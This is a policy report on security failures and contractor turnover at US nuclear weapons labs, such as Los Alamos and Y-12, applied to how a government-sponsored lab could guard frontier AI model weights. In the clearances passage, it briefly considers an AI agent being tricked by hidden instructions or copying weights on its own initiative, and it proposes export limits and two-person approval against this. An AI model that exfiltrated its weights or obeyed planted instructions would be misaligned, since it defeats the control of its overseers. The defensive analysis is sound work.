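The board proposed either a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE or a fully independent one like NASA. Congress chose the first, and the new agency, NNSA, began work in 2000. The board had warned that reorganisation would probably not be enough. DOE had had nine secretaries in 22 years, and its officials had learned to defeat reforms by waiting for the reformers to leave.

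The labs needed better management, and punishing them could not provide it. John Hamre, a former deputy defense secretary who led a commission on the labs, wrote in *Science and Security at Risk* (Issues in Science and Technology) that he had expected to deal mainly with the security breaches and DOE's harsh response to them. He came to think that the vitality of the labs' science was at risk.

### Missing drives and imaginary disks

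NNSA was a few months old when Los Alamos lost two hard drives containing nuclear weapons data. The drives belonged to the Nuclear Emergency Search Team, which responds to nuclear threats. Team members discovered the loss on 7 May 2000, when they went to secure the drives from an approaching wildfire. According to Route Fifty's *Hard drives probably disappeared in March, FBI says* (2000), 26 people on the team could enter the vault without restriction, and the team waited nearly three weeks to tell the lab's director.

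The drives turned up in June behind a photocopier, in a room that searchers had already checked repeatedly, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Lost Los Alamos Hard Drives Found Behind Lab Copier*. The FBI closed the case without finding out who had moved them. Nextgov's *FBI ends Los Alamos investigation* (2001) reports that the bureau found no evidence of harm to national security. That finding is limited reassurance, because the director had conceded that someone could have taken the drives home and copied them unnoticed.

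William Broad reported that the disciplinary action extended to the director and people at the university. Rudman also blamed DOE, which he thought had done little about his board's recommendations, according to Nextgov's *DOE ignored year-old security report* (2000).

The 2004 shutdown was far more disruptive. On 7 July staff reported the loss of two classified disks, although this time nothing was actually missing. A week later a laser partially blinded a student, and on 16 July the director, Peter Nanos, suspended almost all work. GAO's *Stand-Down Of Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2005) records that low-risk work, which made up 341 of the lab's 384 activities, had resumed by mid-August. Most of the highest-risk work restarted between October and February, so many accounts say the shutdown lasted seven months. The last restrictions ended in May 2005.

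By mid-August 2004, there were already reports that the disks had never existed (Physics Today, *Los Alamos Halts Work in Wake of Apparent Security Breach*, 2004). DOE eventually confirmed this. Staff had recorded bar codes for two disks that nobody made (CBS News, *'Missing' Nuke Disks Never Existed*). The lab later admitted that it might have solved the mystery quickly if two employees hadn't falsified an inventory sheet to show that the disks existed (Associated Press, *Los Alamos Shutdown Costly*).

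The usually cited cost, $370 million, is NNSA's upper limit. It is too high because it counts each unit as fully idle until the unit's last activity restarted. The lab's own estimate of $121 million is probably too low because it leaves out most support costs. GAO could not determine the true cost because the lab had not tracked how people spent their time.

The government paid for nearly all of the shutdown, though NNSA disputed $14.3 million. The university lost $5.8 million of a possible $8.7 million fee, and the lab fired four workers. The shutdown had some benefits. Staff identified more than 3,400 safety and security concerns, destroyed about 15,000 pieces of classified portable media and moved the remaining 20,000 into 20 central libraries.

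Those libraries did not prevent the next breach. In October 2006 local police found classified documents at the home of a subcontractor's employee, who had carried them out on paper and on a thumb drive. Investigators from the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) blamed lax procedures that the university had put in place, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Big nuclear fine proposed for UC*. NNSA's *Final Notice of Violation* (2007) fined the university $3 million, which a settlement later reduced to $2.8 million. Physics Today's *DOE fines LANL managers* reports a $300,000 fine for the company-led consortium that had taken over in June 2006.

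These were small sums for secrets of this kind. The Department of Energy (2007) noted that it would have fined the university $1.1 million for separate safety violations if Congress had not exempted the university from such penalties at the time.

Security at the lab did seem to improve. Government Executive's *Los Alamos National Lab improves information security* (2008) reports that incidents fell from 18 in 2005 to four in 2007. But two years is a short period, and the count includes only incidents that someone noticed and reported. GAO doubted that the gains would last, partly because NNSA's yearly fee did too little to reward long-term improvement.

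### Three protesters at Y-12

The Y-12 complex in Tennessee processes and stores uranium for nuclear weapons. Before dawn on 28 July 2012, three peace activists, one of them an 82-year-old nun, cut through three fences and reached the building that holds the site's highly enriched uranium. They defaced the walls and hit them with a hammer, but took nothing. The site's defences cost about $150 million a year.

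The Department of Energy Office of Inspector General's *Inquiry into the Security Breach at the National Nuclear Security Administration's Y-12* (2012) found that almost every layer of security failed. A fixed camera covering that stretch of fence had been broken for about six months. A movable camera showed the intruders, but the officer operating it didn't notice them. Another officer silenced an alarm without looking outside. Guards who heard the hammering assumed it was maintenance work, and the first officer to arrive noticed the protesters only when they walked up to his vehicle to surrender.

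NNSA had hired B&W Y-12 to run the site and maintain its cameras and alarms, and WSI-Oak Ridge to supply the guards. The guard company had raised many concerns about a new security system, but the site operator's project manager deferred many of them as later improvements. Neither company was responsible for making the people and the equipment work together.

Federal officials shared the blame. They received a daily list of broken equipment but told the inspector general they could no longer order repairs. They believed the contractor assurance system barred them from stepping in as long as the company had recorded the fault and arranged a substitute, such as sending a guard to look. NNSA rated the site's security highly, using reports based on the contractors' own assessments.

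Afterwards NNSA put the guards under the site operator and gave the operator 30 days to explain why it should keep its contract. The guard company fired the officer who had arrested the protesters. *Guard Scapegoated in Y-12 Security Debacle*, by the watchdog group POGO, argues that he took the blame for his superiors. The inspector general found his response poor, but the broken camera was a separate failure that he could not have fixed by responding faster.

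Later that summer, a federal inspector found a copy of the next day's test for guards in a guard official's patrol car, according to the Department of Energy Office of Inspector General. The test was meant to help show whether security had improved, and advance access to it could have made the results misleading.

### Were the contractors to blame?

Outside reviewers eventually lost confidence in the 1999 reform. The National Research Council criticised NNSA in 2013. A year later, a panel set up by Congress and led by Norman Augustine, a former aerospace executive, and Richard Mies, a retired admiral, concluded that NNSA had failed to become the effective agency Congress intended. Semi-autonomy had added another layer of officials without making anyone clearly responsible, and the panel recommended bringing NNSA back under closer control by the energy secretary.

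Contractors caused several of the failures directly. They neglected cameras, let classified files move to open computers and kept unreliable inventories. Los Alamos officials told GAO that the rules were adequate and that employees knew them, but that many thought safety precautions were too cumbersome and not really necessary. A good operator should have changed that attitude.

Still, contractor operation doesn't explain why Los Alamos had so much trouble. NNSA's local manager thought the lab's safety culture was much less rigorous than those of other DOE sites, nearly all of which were also run by contractors. Direct federal employment doesn't guarantee security. Two of the most damaging spies in American history, Aldrich Ames at the CIA and Robert Hanssen at the FBI, were federal employees.

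Federal managers also granted the clearances, divided the work at Y-12 and accepted the ratings that hid its problems, all decisions that no contractor could have made. Contractor operation seems to add a division between agency and operator that can leave it unclear who is responsible, and DOE seems to have managed that division badly. A sponsor of an AI lab should make one operator responsible for all security on the site, and give its own inspectors clear power to order repairs.

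### Why model weights are harder to guard

A frontier model is more like Lee's computer files than plutonium. A model with a trillion parameters, stored at one byte each, takes up one terabyte. It would fit on a drive smaller than a phone, and a 100-gigabit-per-second connection could copy it in about 80 seconds.

An inventory would not reveal that someone had copied a model, because the original stays in place. Stealing plutonium reduces the stock, but even that loss can be hard to spot because records and measurements often disagree. Over the 50 years from 1944, DOE's records differed from its measured stocks of nuclear material by a total of 6,174 pounds. Officials have generally attributed such gaps to measurement error and residue left in machinery.

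A model also can't be used while locked in a vault, because it has to run on many connected chips. At a large lab, thousands of staff and AI agents may use it every day. By comparison, only 26 people had unrestricted access to two hard drives that Los Alamos couldn't trace.

A lab can make a model's weights harder to steal by limiting how fast data leaves its secured computers, since most users need only the model's answers, which are tiny compared with its weights. At a limit of one megabyte per second, copying a one-terabyte model would take more than 11 days, which should be long enough for the lab to notice. A government lab with a few thousand users could work within such a limit more easily than a company serving millions of customers. The limit would have to cover every route out, including backups and portable drives.

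Gekker, Steratore and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Priorities*, asked more than 20 leaders and experts from industry, government and other fields what would most improve AI security. Three of their ten most important priorities bear directly on protecting weights inside a lab:

- Permission frameworks would set and record what each AI agent may do. They came third.
- Confidential computing protects weights while a model is running by keeping them in a sealed-off part of the hardware. It came fourth.
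- A secure weight module would be a tamper-resistant device that holds the weights. It came eighth, and engineers still have to design and build it.

Some of the authors work for Irregular, which sells security testing to AI labs and helped design the study. RAND had independent reviewers check for bias. The three measures above make sense regardless of who sells them, but the second-place ranking of better testing standards among cost-effective measures calls for the most caution, because Irregular could profit from such standards.

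These protections would be easiest to use at a lab that guards or tests finished models. Researchers who train a model have to change its weights constantly, and those who study its inner workings need to read them. A training lab would therefore have to give more people and programs access to the weights.

### Which nuclear controls carry over?

| Nuclear control | Use for model weights | What an AI lab would have to add |
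|---|---|---|
| Classification by law | Covers a model that contains nuclear secrets, but not frontier models in general | Contract rules for unclassified weights |
| Clearances | Useful for people with direct access | Narrow permissions for AI agents |
| Compartments | Useful, especially for separating weights from training methods | A way for researchers to work without a full copy |
| Guards and vaults | Protect the building and its chips | Limits on data leaving the network |
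| Inventories | Find missing drives but not copied files | Records of every access, with automatic alarms |
| Counterintelligence | Useful against recruitment by foreign spies | Intelligence about attacks on AI companies |
| Fines | Weak at the levels DOE has used | A much larger loss of fee for serious lapses |

Clearances are the control that changes most. A background check looks for debts, foreign ties and dishonesty, so it is not much help in vetting an AI agent. An outsider might trick an agent with instructions hidden in a document, or the agent might try to copy the weights on its own initiative. Gekker and colleagues include attacks by AI systems on their host computers among the threats labs should plan for. An agent that writes training code should therefore be unable to export weights, however well it has behaved. Two people should have to approve any export, and neither should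 be able to delegate that approval to an agent.

Isolating the computers from the internet would also help. A lab could store finished models on an isolated network and let staff use them there. Isolating all of its research would be harder, because AI researchers and agents depend on outside software and information. The lab could develop methods with small models on an open network, then move approved code to the isolated network for large training runs. It would still have to protect the open network, which would hold valuable research. GAO's *Information Security* (2008) describes security lapses on Los Alamos's unclassified network, which contained sensitive information.

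### When companies and national labs share systems

Los Alamos runs OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, one of its supercomputers. CSIS's *A Security Perspective on U.S. National Labs' AI Partnerships* argues that such partnerships give attackers more ways in. The labs keep classified weapons systems on isolated networks, but much of the surrounding work uses shared data stores and cloud tools. A spy who couldn't break into a weapons lab might get its data from a partner with weaker security. Silk Typhoon, a hacking group linked to China, has reached other targets this way, using stolen access keys and compromised cloud accounts.

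CSIS also sees a risk of escalation. If hackers stole an AI company's secrets from systems close to nuclear work, the government might think they were after the weapons and respond more forcefully. That prospect might deter some attackers, but relying on it would be dangerous because each side would have to guess the other's intentions correctly. Keeping frontier models on a separate network from nuclear work would reduce the confusion but make those models harder to use on weapons data.

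CSIS recommends strict approval and identity checks for every partner in the government's planned system for sharing scientific data, with the most sensitive data staying inside the labs. A sponsor could apply the same rule to model weights. For example, a company's engineers could visit the lab to maintain their model but not take home a version trained on government data.

### What is DOE's experience worth?

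Poneman argued for using the national labs partly because their contractors had decades of experience handling secrets. Some of what came with that experience, such as armed guards and contacts in the intelligence agencies, would be useful immediately and could take a new AI lab years to acquire.

The labs' security record is weakest in the control of computers and insiders, where a model would be most vulnerable. The 1999 board condemned that control while praising the labs' physical defences, and breaches at Los Alamos over the next seven years bore out the criticism. At Y-12, even the physical defences later decayed while everyone reported that they were working. The evidence supports using a DOE site to store a small number of models with few users, but gives much weaker support for housing a busy training lab there.

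The public knows about the false inventory at Los Alamos and the broken camera at Y-12 because federal auditors investigated and published their findings. AI companies face no comparable public inspection, so the absence of known thefts doesn't show that they are safer and may mean only that nobody has looked hard enough.

A sponsor could settle some of this by testing a site before sending it any weights. It could load a worthless model of realistic size and pay an outside team to spend several months trying to copy it, with help from a few of the site's staff. Given what happened with the guards' test at Y-12, neither the operator nor the local federal office should know when the attempt will begin.

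## Judging and replacing an operator

An operator that let an outside team copy its model would probably lose part of its fee. If it kept failing, the sponsor could, as a last resort, open the lab's operating contract to new bidders, which is called recompetition. The sponsor decides not to extend the contract, asks for proposals, scores them and picks a winner. The winner then spends several months learning the site while the old operator still runs it.

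When a new operator takes over a lab, the government keeps the land, buildings and equipment, and most of the staff keep their jobs. When the Department of Energy chose a new operator for Los Alamos in 2005, it guaranteed a job at the same pay to every employee except the top managers and those who chose to retire. A recompetition therefore changes the senior management, the operator's procedures and the name of the employer.

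The Department of Energy (DOE) used to open its lab contracts to competition only rarely. According to the department's *Competing the Management and Operations Contracts for DOE's National Laboratories* (2003), a report by an advisory commission, DOE and its predecessors had competed the contracts of only 8 of 18 major labs in 57 years. The Congressional Research Service reports that from fiscal year 1998 to 2009, Congress required DOE to compete every lab contract unless the energy secretary justified an exception. DOE now decides case by case. It generally competes a contract when the operator has done badly, when it sees a chance of lower costs or better technical work, when other capable bidders exist, or when it wants to change the lab's mission.

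### Los Alamos opens to bidders

Energy secretary Spencer Abraham announced on 30 April 2003 that DOE would open the Los Alamos contract to bids when it expired in 2005. The University of California had held the contract since 1943 without competition. In the Department of Energy's *DOE To Compete Los Alamos National Laboratory Management and Operations Contract* (2003), Abraham held the university responsible for "systemic management failures" that came to light in 2002.

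DOE's own ratings had given little warning. For fiscal year 2002, the department graded Los Alamos "Excellent", the second-highest of five grades, in science, general management and operations. The advisory commission found that DOE used only the top two grades in practice. It also doubted that the local federal officials who wrote the first drafts of the ratings were objective, since they often worked beside the lab's staff for years and were partly grading their own supervision.

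Abraham let the university's contract run out instead of dismissing it at once. Two senior officials had warned that immediate dismissal would cause "extraordinary disruption", according to Route Fifty's *Energy will seek bids to manage Los Alamos* (2003). Abraham told officials to protect the staff's jobs and pensions, and he encouraged the university to bid. Officials began preparing the competition in May 2004 and chose a winner in December 2005. The new operator took over on 1 June 2006, 37 months after Abraham's announcement.

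The university had earned a fee of at most $8.7 million a year, while the new contract offered up to $79 million, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Next Los Alamos Lab Manager to Get Hefty Pay Hike* (2005). In practice the fee came to about $60 million. NNSA told the National Research Council that it had raised the fee to attract industrial bidders.

Lockheed Martin bid for the Los Alamos contract with the University of Texas, but lost to Los Alamos National Security, a consortium of the University of California, Bechtel and two other companies. The University of California was thus part of the winning team, even though its failures as operator had led to the competition. The Los Angeles Times' *UC Retains Contract for Los Alamos* called the result a "face-saving victory" for the university. The university had chosen Michael Anastasio, who was already running Livermore for it, to lead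 its bid.

### The waste drum and the second competition

The consortium had a seven-year contract and could earn up to 13 more years through good performance. These extra years, called award terms, were supposed to give it a strong reason to run the lab safely.

In June 2013 the lab stopped work at its main plutonium facility after a series of safety violations, including one in which workers put plutonium rods dangerously close together. The facility took more than three years to recover fully. Workers also packed a drum of nuclear waste with an absorbent that was incompatible with its contents. The drum went to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant, an underground repository elsewhere in New Mexico, where it exploded in February 2014 and released a small amount of radiation above ground. The repository, which had another accident that month, closed for nearly three years. GAO's *Review of the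 National Nuclear Security Administration Report* (2020) puts the recovery costs in the hundreds of millions of dollars and notes that other DOE sites could not dispose of their waste in the meantime.

The consortium missed its safety requirements every fiscal year from 2012 to 2015, and each time it failed to earn another year on its contract. NNSA also cut its fee for 2014. After the fourth miss, according to GAO, NNSA took back the extra years it had already granted and decided to recompete the contract. The contract ended in 2018 instead of 2026.

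NNSA asked for proposals in October 2017, received four, and chose Triad in June 2018. The Department of Energy extended the old contract to give Triad a full four months to take over, which it did on 1 November (Department of Energy, 2019). Triad is a nonprofit with three members, one of which is the University of California, which has been part of every operator since 1943. Reporters asked at the time how much would improve under a team that included one of the previous managers.

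| Operator of Los Alamos | Years | Yearly fee | Length of contract |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of California alone | 1943–2006 | At most $8.7 million by the end | Repeated renewals without rival bids |
| Los Alamos National Security | 2006–2018 | About $60 million | 7 years, plus up to 13 for good performance |
| Triad | Since 2018 | 1% of estimated costs, plus up to 1.275% for performance | 5 years, plus five one-year options |

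The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) sensibly gave Triad, the operator of Los Alamos, options instead of award terms. Award terms had committed NNSA to extra years well in advance, even if the operator's work then got worse, while options let it wait until 60 days before each extra year to decide. But in December 2022 it exercised all five options at once, citing the need for continuity, according to its *NNSA announces extension of terms for Los Alamos National Laboratory* (2022). Triad's ratings in its first three years had ranged from 66.3% to 88%.

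Triad therefore still holds the contract in December 2026 and will keep it until 30 October 2028. NNSA has no more option years to withhold. When NNSA complained in 2025 about late construction and late reporting, it could reduce Triad's fee, but it could not shorten Triad's term except by ending the contract early.

### Other sites

Y-12 got a new operator the year after protesters reached its uranium building. NNSA combined the site with Pantex, a weapons plant in Texas, under a single contract with Consolidated Nuclear Security. According to GAO, the purpose was to reduce costs, and the company proposed to save about $2.9 billion over ten years. *Y-12/Pantex Mgmt. Consolidation Has Already Saved $80M, NNSA Says* (Jacobson, 2015) reported that NNSA was claiming $80 million in savings by March 2015. That month GAO criticised NNSA's report to Congress on the competition for not clearly or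 completely describing the expected benefits and costs.

At Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, by contrast, Battelle has worked under the same contract since 1964, and kept it even after the Department of Energy (2006) announced that a competition for the lab was under way. Long tenure remains common at other labs. *Energy Department Signs Contract to Extend Management of Argonne National Laboratory* (Bennet, 2026) reports a new five-year contract for Argonne's existing operator, starting on 1 October 2026.

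The comparison with Pacific Northwest mostly shows that a lab can keep the same operator for 60 years if its sponsor remains satisfied. It is weak evidence that leaving an operator alone produces a better lab, because DOE is more likely to replace operators that have failed, and it does not ask Pacific Northwest to make plutonium parts for warheads.

### Did competition help?

DOE has taken very different positions on whether competing a lab contract improves performance. In 2006 its under secretary for science, Raymond Orbach, said that "competition always results in better contracts and improved operations". Three years later the department wrote that new operators had in most cases not outperformed the old ones, and that it might have got the same improvements without competing. The later judgement is more credible, because Orbach was announcing three new competitions at the time, although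 DOE in 2009 was also defending its decision to stop competing every contract. A GAO official had told Congress much the same in 2003, according to Government Executive's *House panel questions contracting policies for national labs* (2003): "Just competing a contract does not ensure that contractor performance will improve."

Safety at Los Alamos has improved under Triad, but unevenly. Under the old consortium, about 300 of the plutonium facility's roughly 400 studies on preventing an accidental chain reaction did not meet the rules. By 2022 Triad had nearly cleared that backlog, and managers were reporting incidents they were involved in. Yet in February 2021 welding shards briefly burned in a waste drum, which showed that Triad had overlooked certain chemical reactions. A federal safety board found a similar omission in the facility's safety analyses. The lab still had a version of the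 problem behind the 2014 explosion, despite the change of operator.

Competition raised costs in 2006 and lowered them slightly in 2018. The National Research Council put the extra cost at Los Alamos and Livermore at roughly $100 million a year, though such figures are uncertain. Livermore's director put that lab's increase at $130 million, while the council's committee estimated $70 million. In 2018 NNSA expected lower fees to save $76.1 million over ten years, or about 0.3% of the contract's cost. GAO calculated that NNSA had saved $35.1 million after three years, not counting the $12.4 million cost of the transition. Nobody has shown a clear effect on science in either direction.

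### Discipline, caution and fees

The 2003 commission made the best general case for opening lab contracts to competition. It argued that the risk of losing a contract produces good work in ways that supervision alone cannot, and that even top labs can become complacent without that risk. The University of California's behaviour fits this argument, since it was already taking what Abraham called "vigorous action" to correct its problems by the time he announced the competition.

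The consortium that followed is strong evidence against relying on the threat of replacement. It stood to lose 13 extra years on its contract and still missed its safety requirements four years in a row. The threat probably failed partly because senior managers lose their jobs when the operator changes, while many failures come from the habits of technicians and supervisors, who stay whoever wins the contract. In 2021 NNSA's safety office found that a decade of corrective measures had not reduced the average number of work stoppages caused by poor discipline in operations. Several NNSA sites had changed operators during that decade.

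The higher fee also did little to make the operator accountable. In 2005, officials said the fee was needed to get the best people and resources, and one argued that good operations make great science possible. The government then paid the consortium about seven times the university's maximum fee, but the consortium failed at operations.

Some lab scientists feared that a large fee would also make managers avoid risky experiments to protect it. The National Research Council asked repeatedly for examples and received none. It did find that staff were becoming more averse to risk, but attributed this partly to officials' declining trust in the labs. GAO's review shows how such caution can backfire. The lab's old rules required so many extra steps for problems labeled medium- or high-risk that staff rarely used those labels. Under Triad, limits on handling plutonium became so strict that federal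 officials worried frustrated staff would bypass them.

An AI operator afraid of losing its contract would have one more reason to play down warning signs. The sponsor should therefore say in advance that hiding an incident or failing to fix its cause is grounds for replacement, and that it will not judge the operator simply by how many incidents it reports.

### What would have to stay behind

A government that owned an AI lab's weights, chips and site could in principle replace the lab's operator, as DOE does, but the threat to do so would not be credible if the lab could not work without the company that ran it. DOE has faced a simpler form of this problem at its labs in Stanford and Berkeley, which stand on university land. The 2003 commission told DOE to negotiate a lease or an option to buy, so that it could still credibly consider another operator.

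An AI sponsor would need similar rights over much more than land. Before hiring the first operator, it should make sure that the next one would receive:

- every important saved version of the model, with whatever is needed to resume training from it
- the training data, along with the legal right to use it
- the code, the safety tests and the records of experiments, including failed ones
- the contracts for electricity, computing and outside software

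Staff would be harder to keep through a change of operator than they were at Los Alamos, where employees could stay in the same town and do the same work for a new employer. Engineers on loan from an AI company could return to the parent company, where they might also own shares. The sponsor could require a separate company to employ everyone at the lab, as Triad does, and bar the parent from recalling people during a handover. Those rules would make the jobs less attractive to anyone who wanted a career at the parent.

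AI tools add a difficulty that DOE has never faced. If the operator's private models write much of the lab's code and help run its experiments, the lab would lose the work those models do when it dismissed the operator. The contract should either keep the models available for a year or two after the operator leaves or require the lab to rely on models that the government holds.

The sponsor could check all this with a yearly drill. A team from outside the operator would try to restart a training run from a saved version, using only what the government owns or has the right to use. If the team failed, the sponsor would know it could not yet replace the operator.

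### Three years against eight months

Replacing an operator takes far longer than training a model. At Los Alamos, both replacements took about three years, counting the first from the 2003 announcement and the second from the end of the consortium's fourth bad year. The handover itself took five months in 2006 and four in 2018. The Department of Energy (2013) tells its officials to start deciding whether to extend or compete a contract at least two years before it expires.

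Choosing among bids can also be slow. NNSA received proposals for the Nevada National Security Site contract in late 2015 and awarded it in May 2017, according to GAO. At Savannah River, whose operator recently earned well under half of its milestone payments, NNSA asked for bids in February 2026 and was still evaluating them in August. It extended the existing contract to September 2027, according to the agency's *NNSA Exercises Option for Savannah River Nuclear Solutions, LLC* (2026).

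If AI companies release a new generation of models about every eight months, they would go through four generations in the time DOE took to replace an operator at Los Alamos. Even a four-month handover would last half a generation. Staff would also leave. The quit rate at Los Alamos was above 7.5% for most of 2019, the year after Triad took over, and Triad attributed this partly to the change. AI researchers would have more outside offers than Los Alamos staff did. Departing managers might also keep access to the weights for months after learning that they had lost the contract, so the sponsor would have to tighten controls on copying as soon as it announced the winner.

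Recompetition is therefore too slow for emergencies, which the right to stop a training run is meant to handle, and for many ordinary failures. A quicker remedy would be to take one task away from the operator. In 2015 DOE moved the clean-up of old waste at Los Alamos from NNSA to its environmental office, which now uses a different contractor. But GAO's *Management and Operating Contracts* found that DOE did not routinely consider alternatives to extending or competing a contract, and NNSA did not consider dividing the work at Los Alamos in 2018.

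An AI sponsor could plan for such a division from the start. If a second organisation already tested models or guarded the network at the lab, it could take over more of that work within weeks. The sponsor could also pay a reserve operator to keep a small team with clearances and knowledge of the lab's systems. This would give more people access to the lab's secrets.

### How many bidders?

The threat of replacement also depends on having someone else to hire. Los Alamos drew four proposals in 2018, a reasonable number, but the same organisations keep appearing. The Congressional Research Service lists 30 operators for the 41 FFRDCs, and Battelle has a part in at least seven of the centres. Bidding is also expensive. DOE estimated in 2009 that each bidder spent $3 million to $5 million, and the 2003 commission wanted the government to help highly qualified nonprofits with the process.

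A lab that tested or guarded AI models could probably attract at least as many bids as Los Alamos did. Several universities and nonprofits such as MITRE, RAND and Battelle could apply, though most would have to hire more AI specialists.

The government would have far fewer possible operators to choose from for a lab that trained frontier models. The Pentagon signed frontier AI contracts with four American companies in 2025, and a few others, including Meta, Amazon and Microsoft, also train large models. Perhaps half a dozen companies therefore have relevant experience, and some of them would not want the job or would be unacceptable to the government. Many possible successors would also compete directly with the first operator. An operator that expected to hand the lab's methods to a rival would be tempted to keep its best ideas out of the lab from the start.

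Before building anything, a sponsor could ask companies for short, non-binding proposals to find out how many serious candidates there are. If only one replies, the sponsor should assume it could not replace that company later. It should then either choose a narrower job that more organisations could do, or reserve more decisions for federal officials than it would with an operator it could dismiss.

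## Whether AI companies could operate government-owned labs

Only a few AI companies could run a lab that trains frontier models, and none of them operates a national laboratory today. An AI company could become an operator in three ways. It could run a separate government site through a subsidiary, as AT&T did at Sandia National Laboratories in New Mexico. It could run a lab with other companies as a consortium. Or the government could take over the whole company and convert it into a lab.

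| | Subsidiary at a government site | Consortium | Converted company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ownership | The government owns the site, and the parent keeps its own business | The same, but members must agree on what each contributes | The government controls the company and takes on its bills |
| Money | The government repays costs, with or without a fee | The same, and members share any fee | The government buys or seizes the company, then funds it |
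| Main conflict | The parent sells a competing model | Several members sell competing models | The lab may compete with private firms |
| Staff | New employees, with people on loan from the parent | People on loan from rival companies | The company's employees, if they stay |

### What AI companies do at the labs now

In December 2025, 24 companies signed memorandums of understanding with DOE to support the Genesis Mission, according to FedScoop's *Energy Department unveils 24 AI research partners in Genesis Mission push*. They included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and Amazon's cloud division. Some already had projects at the labs, while others, such as the New York company Radical AI, had none.

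These memorandums commit a company to very little. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the company's memorandum as a framework for sharing information, and specific projects will need further agreements.

Companies also donate some of their help. Host (2026) reports in *Genesis Mission’s Unique Contracting Model Spurs Industry Contributions* that in July 2026 Google contributed $40 million of AI usage and cloud credits for researchers. An executive at the consultancy Thoughtworks told Host that companies invest first and earn revenue later. Such gifts make commercial sense because scientists who build their methods around one company's models may later pay to keep using them.

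The Department of Energy's (DOE's) *Sample Other Transaction Agreements for DE-FOA-0003612* (2026) use a flexible legal form, outside the normal purchasing rules, for research that DOE helps to fund. The company may have to cover part of the cost. In one version, DOE pays its share as the company completes agreed milestones. After six months, DOE decides whether to continue. DOE's technical representative can't order work outside the agreed project.

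Researchers at the Los Alamos, Livermore and Sandia weapons labs also share OpenAI's frontier models on the Venado supercomputer. The government owns the computer and Triad operates the lab that houses it, so OpenAI is a supplier to a GOCO lab. The Genesis agreements do not give any company an operator's duties.

DOE also plans a Scientific Superintelligence Lab, which would train open-source models in fields where the national labs have unusual data. According to DOE's *Artificial Intelligence & Technology Office*, leading AI companies would share data and co-write research. In those roles, the companies would still be partners rather than operators of the lab.

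### How AT&T ran Sandia

Sandia began as the division of Los Alamos that assembled the first atomic bombs. David Lilienthal, chairman of the Atomic Energy Commission, toured the weapons sites in 1946 and 1947 and was shocked to find that the large stockpile he had expected didn't exist. The commission wanted a factory manager to produce reliable weapons, and the University of California wanted to give up the work because its Regents thought it unsuitable for a university in peacetime.

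On 13 May 1949 President Truman wrote to Leroy Wilson, president of AT&T, offering the company the chance to perform "an exceptional service in the national interest" by running Sandia. AT&T owned both Bell Laboratories and the manufacturer Western Electric, so it could combine research with production. But the Justice Department had sued in January to break up that combination. *Contracting in the National Interest* (Furman 1988) describes how Wilson sought assurances that running Sandia would not count against AT&T in court. He also insisted on taking no fee, partly to avoid the "merchants of death" label that had hurt DuPont.

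AT&T took over Sandia on 1 November 1949 through a new subsidiary, Sandia Corporation, with $1,000 of capital. The subsidiary needed no more because the government owned the buildings and equipment and paid the bills from its own bank account. Furman repeats a story that when a US marshal asked about the corporation's assets in 1979, staff showed him a box containing a $1,000 savings bond.

General James McCormack, who negotiated for the commission, wanted a fee so that the government could make AT&T "pay for blunders". AT&T refused, and argued that a company working for nothing should have more freedom. The contract mainly required AT&T to follow "good industrial practice". Until 1983, AT&T could sell the lab only communications equipment.

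Furman, writing for Sandia's own history project, concludes that AT&T had little to gain except the government's goodwill. But the same account suggests that this goodwill was valuable. Wilson recorded that Lilienthal had hinted the Justice Department would not press its antitrust suit. The suit was delayed until 1951 but then went ahead, and AT&T kept Western Electric when it settled in 1956. It is not known how much Sandia affected these outcomes. An AI company under investigation might volunteer to run a lab for similar reasons, so a sponsor should keep any such case out of the negotiations.

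AT&T announced its departure in 1992 and left the following year. The Los Angeles Times' *AT&T to Quit as Manager of Weapons Lab* describes AT&T as having moved from a public service ethic to a focus on profit. AT&T was also worried about liability for accidents and pollution, which DOE was pushing its contractors to accept. Martin Marietta, later Lockheed Martin, took over, and Honeywell followed in 2017, according to Sandia Lab News' *Timeline shows key negotiations that launched Sandia Lab* (2019). Both ran the lab through subsidiaries, and Lockheed Martin took a fee. AT&T had run the lab without a fee, which suited a regulated telephone monopoly, and it left within a decade of its break-up in 1984.

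### An AI company behind the same wall

An AI company could easily set up a subsidiary like Sandia Corporation. Anthropic might find unpaid work easier to defend to shareholders than AT&T did. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company as a public benefit corporation, which must balance investors' interests against those of other people its conduct affects.

Staffing the subsidiary would be harder. When AT&T took over Sandia, only 14 of the lab's 1,742 employees came from the Bell System. The number rose to about 70 in 1953 but fell to 13 out of 8,200 by 1987. AT&T supplied top managers and occasional specialists, while the staff it inherited from the University of California already knew how to build the weapons. The national labs have many AI scientists and supercomputing experts, but no team that trains models at the level of the leading companies. An AI company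 would probably have to lend the lab hundreds of people, who would expect to return to the parent company.

AT&T also didn't sell nuclear weapons, whereas an AI company would sell a close substitute for what the lab was making. If one of the company's engineers found a way to halve the cost of training, the company would profit by using the method in its commercial model first, and the sponsor might never learn that the lab had gone without it. Staff could also use what they learned from secret government data to improve the company's products.

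A sales ban like AT&T's would stop the operator from steering the lab towards its own cloud services, but it wouldn't solve either of these problems. The conflict-of-interest terms in the Genesis agreements wouldn't solve them either. They require a company to write a policy, disclose its conflicts and work out a plan with DOE to reduce them, which may be enough for a research project. An operating contract should also require the parent to share any training method with the lab within a fixed time of using it commercially, and to let cleared auditors inspect both the parent's code and the lab's.

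Stricter separation between the lab and its parent company would weaken the lab. jhallard argues that frontier companies stay ahead partly through feedback from their products. Customers' use of a model produces data for training the next one, and better coding models help researchers build new models faster. A secret lab with a few thousand users would get much less of that data, so it would have to use the parent company's data and models or do without them.

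### Sharing the job among rivals

Associated Universities, an early version of a consortium, operated Brookhaven National Laboratory in New York State. Nine universities had created the corporation, and Furman notes that its no-fee contract was a precedent for AT&T's. Participants in the 2025 forecasting workshop thought a consortium was the most likely form of government-led AI project.

Members of the existing lab consortia have mostly brought different strengths. At Los Alamos in 2006, the University of California knew the science and Bechtel knew how to manage large construction projects. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google would all bring the same expertise, and they sell competing products, so each would benefit from holding back its best methods while the others contributed theirs. The sponsor could limit this withholding by asking for contributions it can check, such as chips, money or named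 researchers for a fixed term.

Including rivals would make the sponsor less dependent on any one of them. If one member withdrew, the others' staff would already have clearances and know the lab's systems, which could shorten the process of replacing an operator, which usually takes DOE years.

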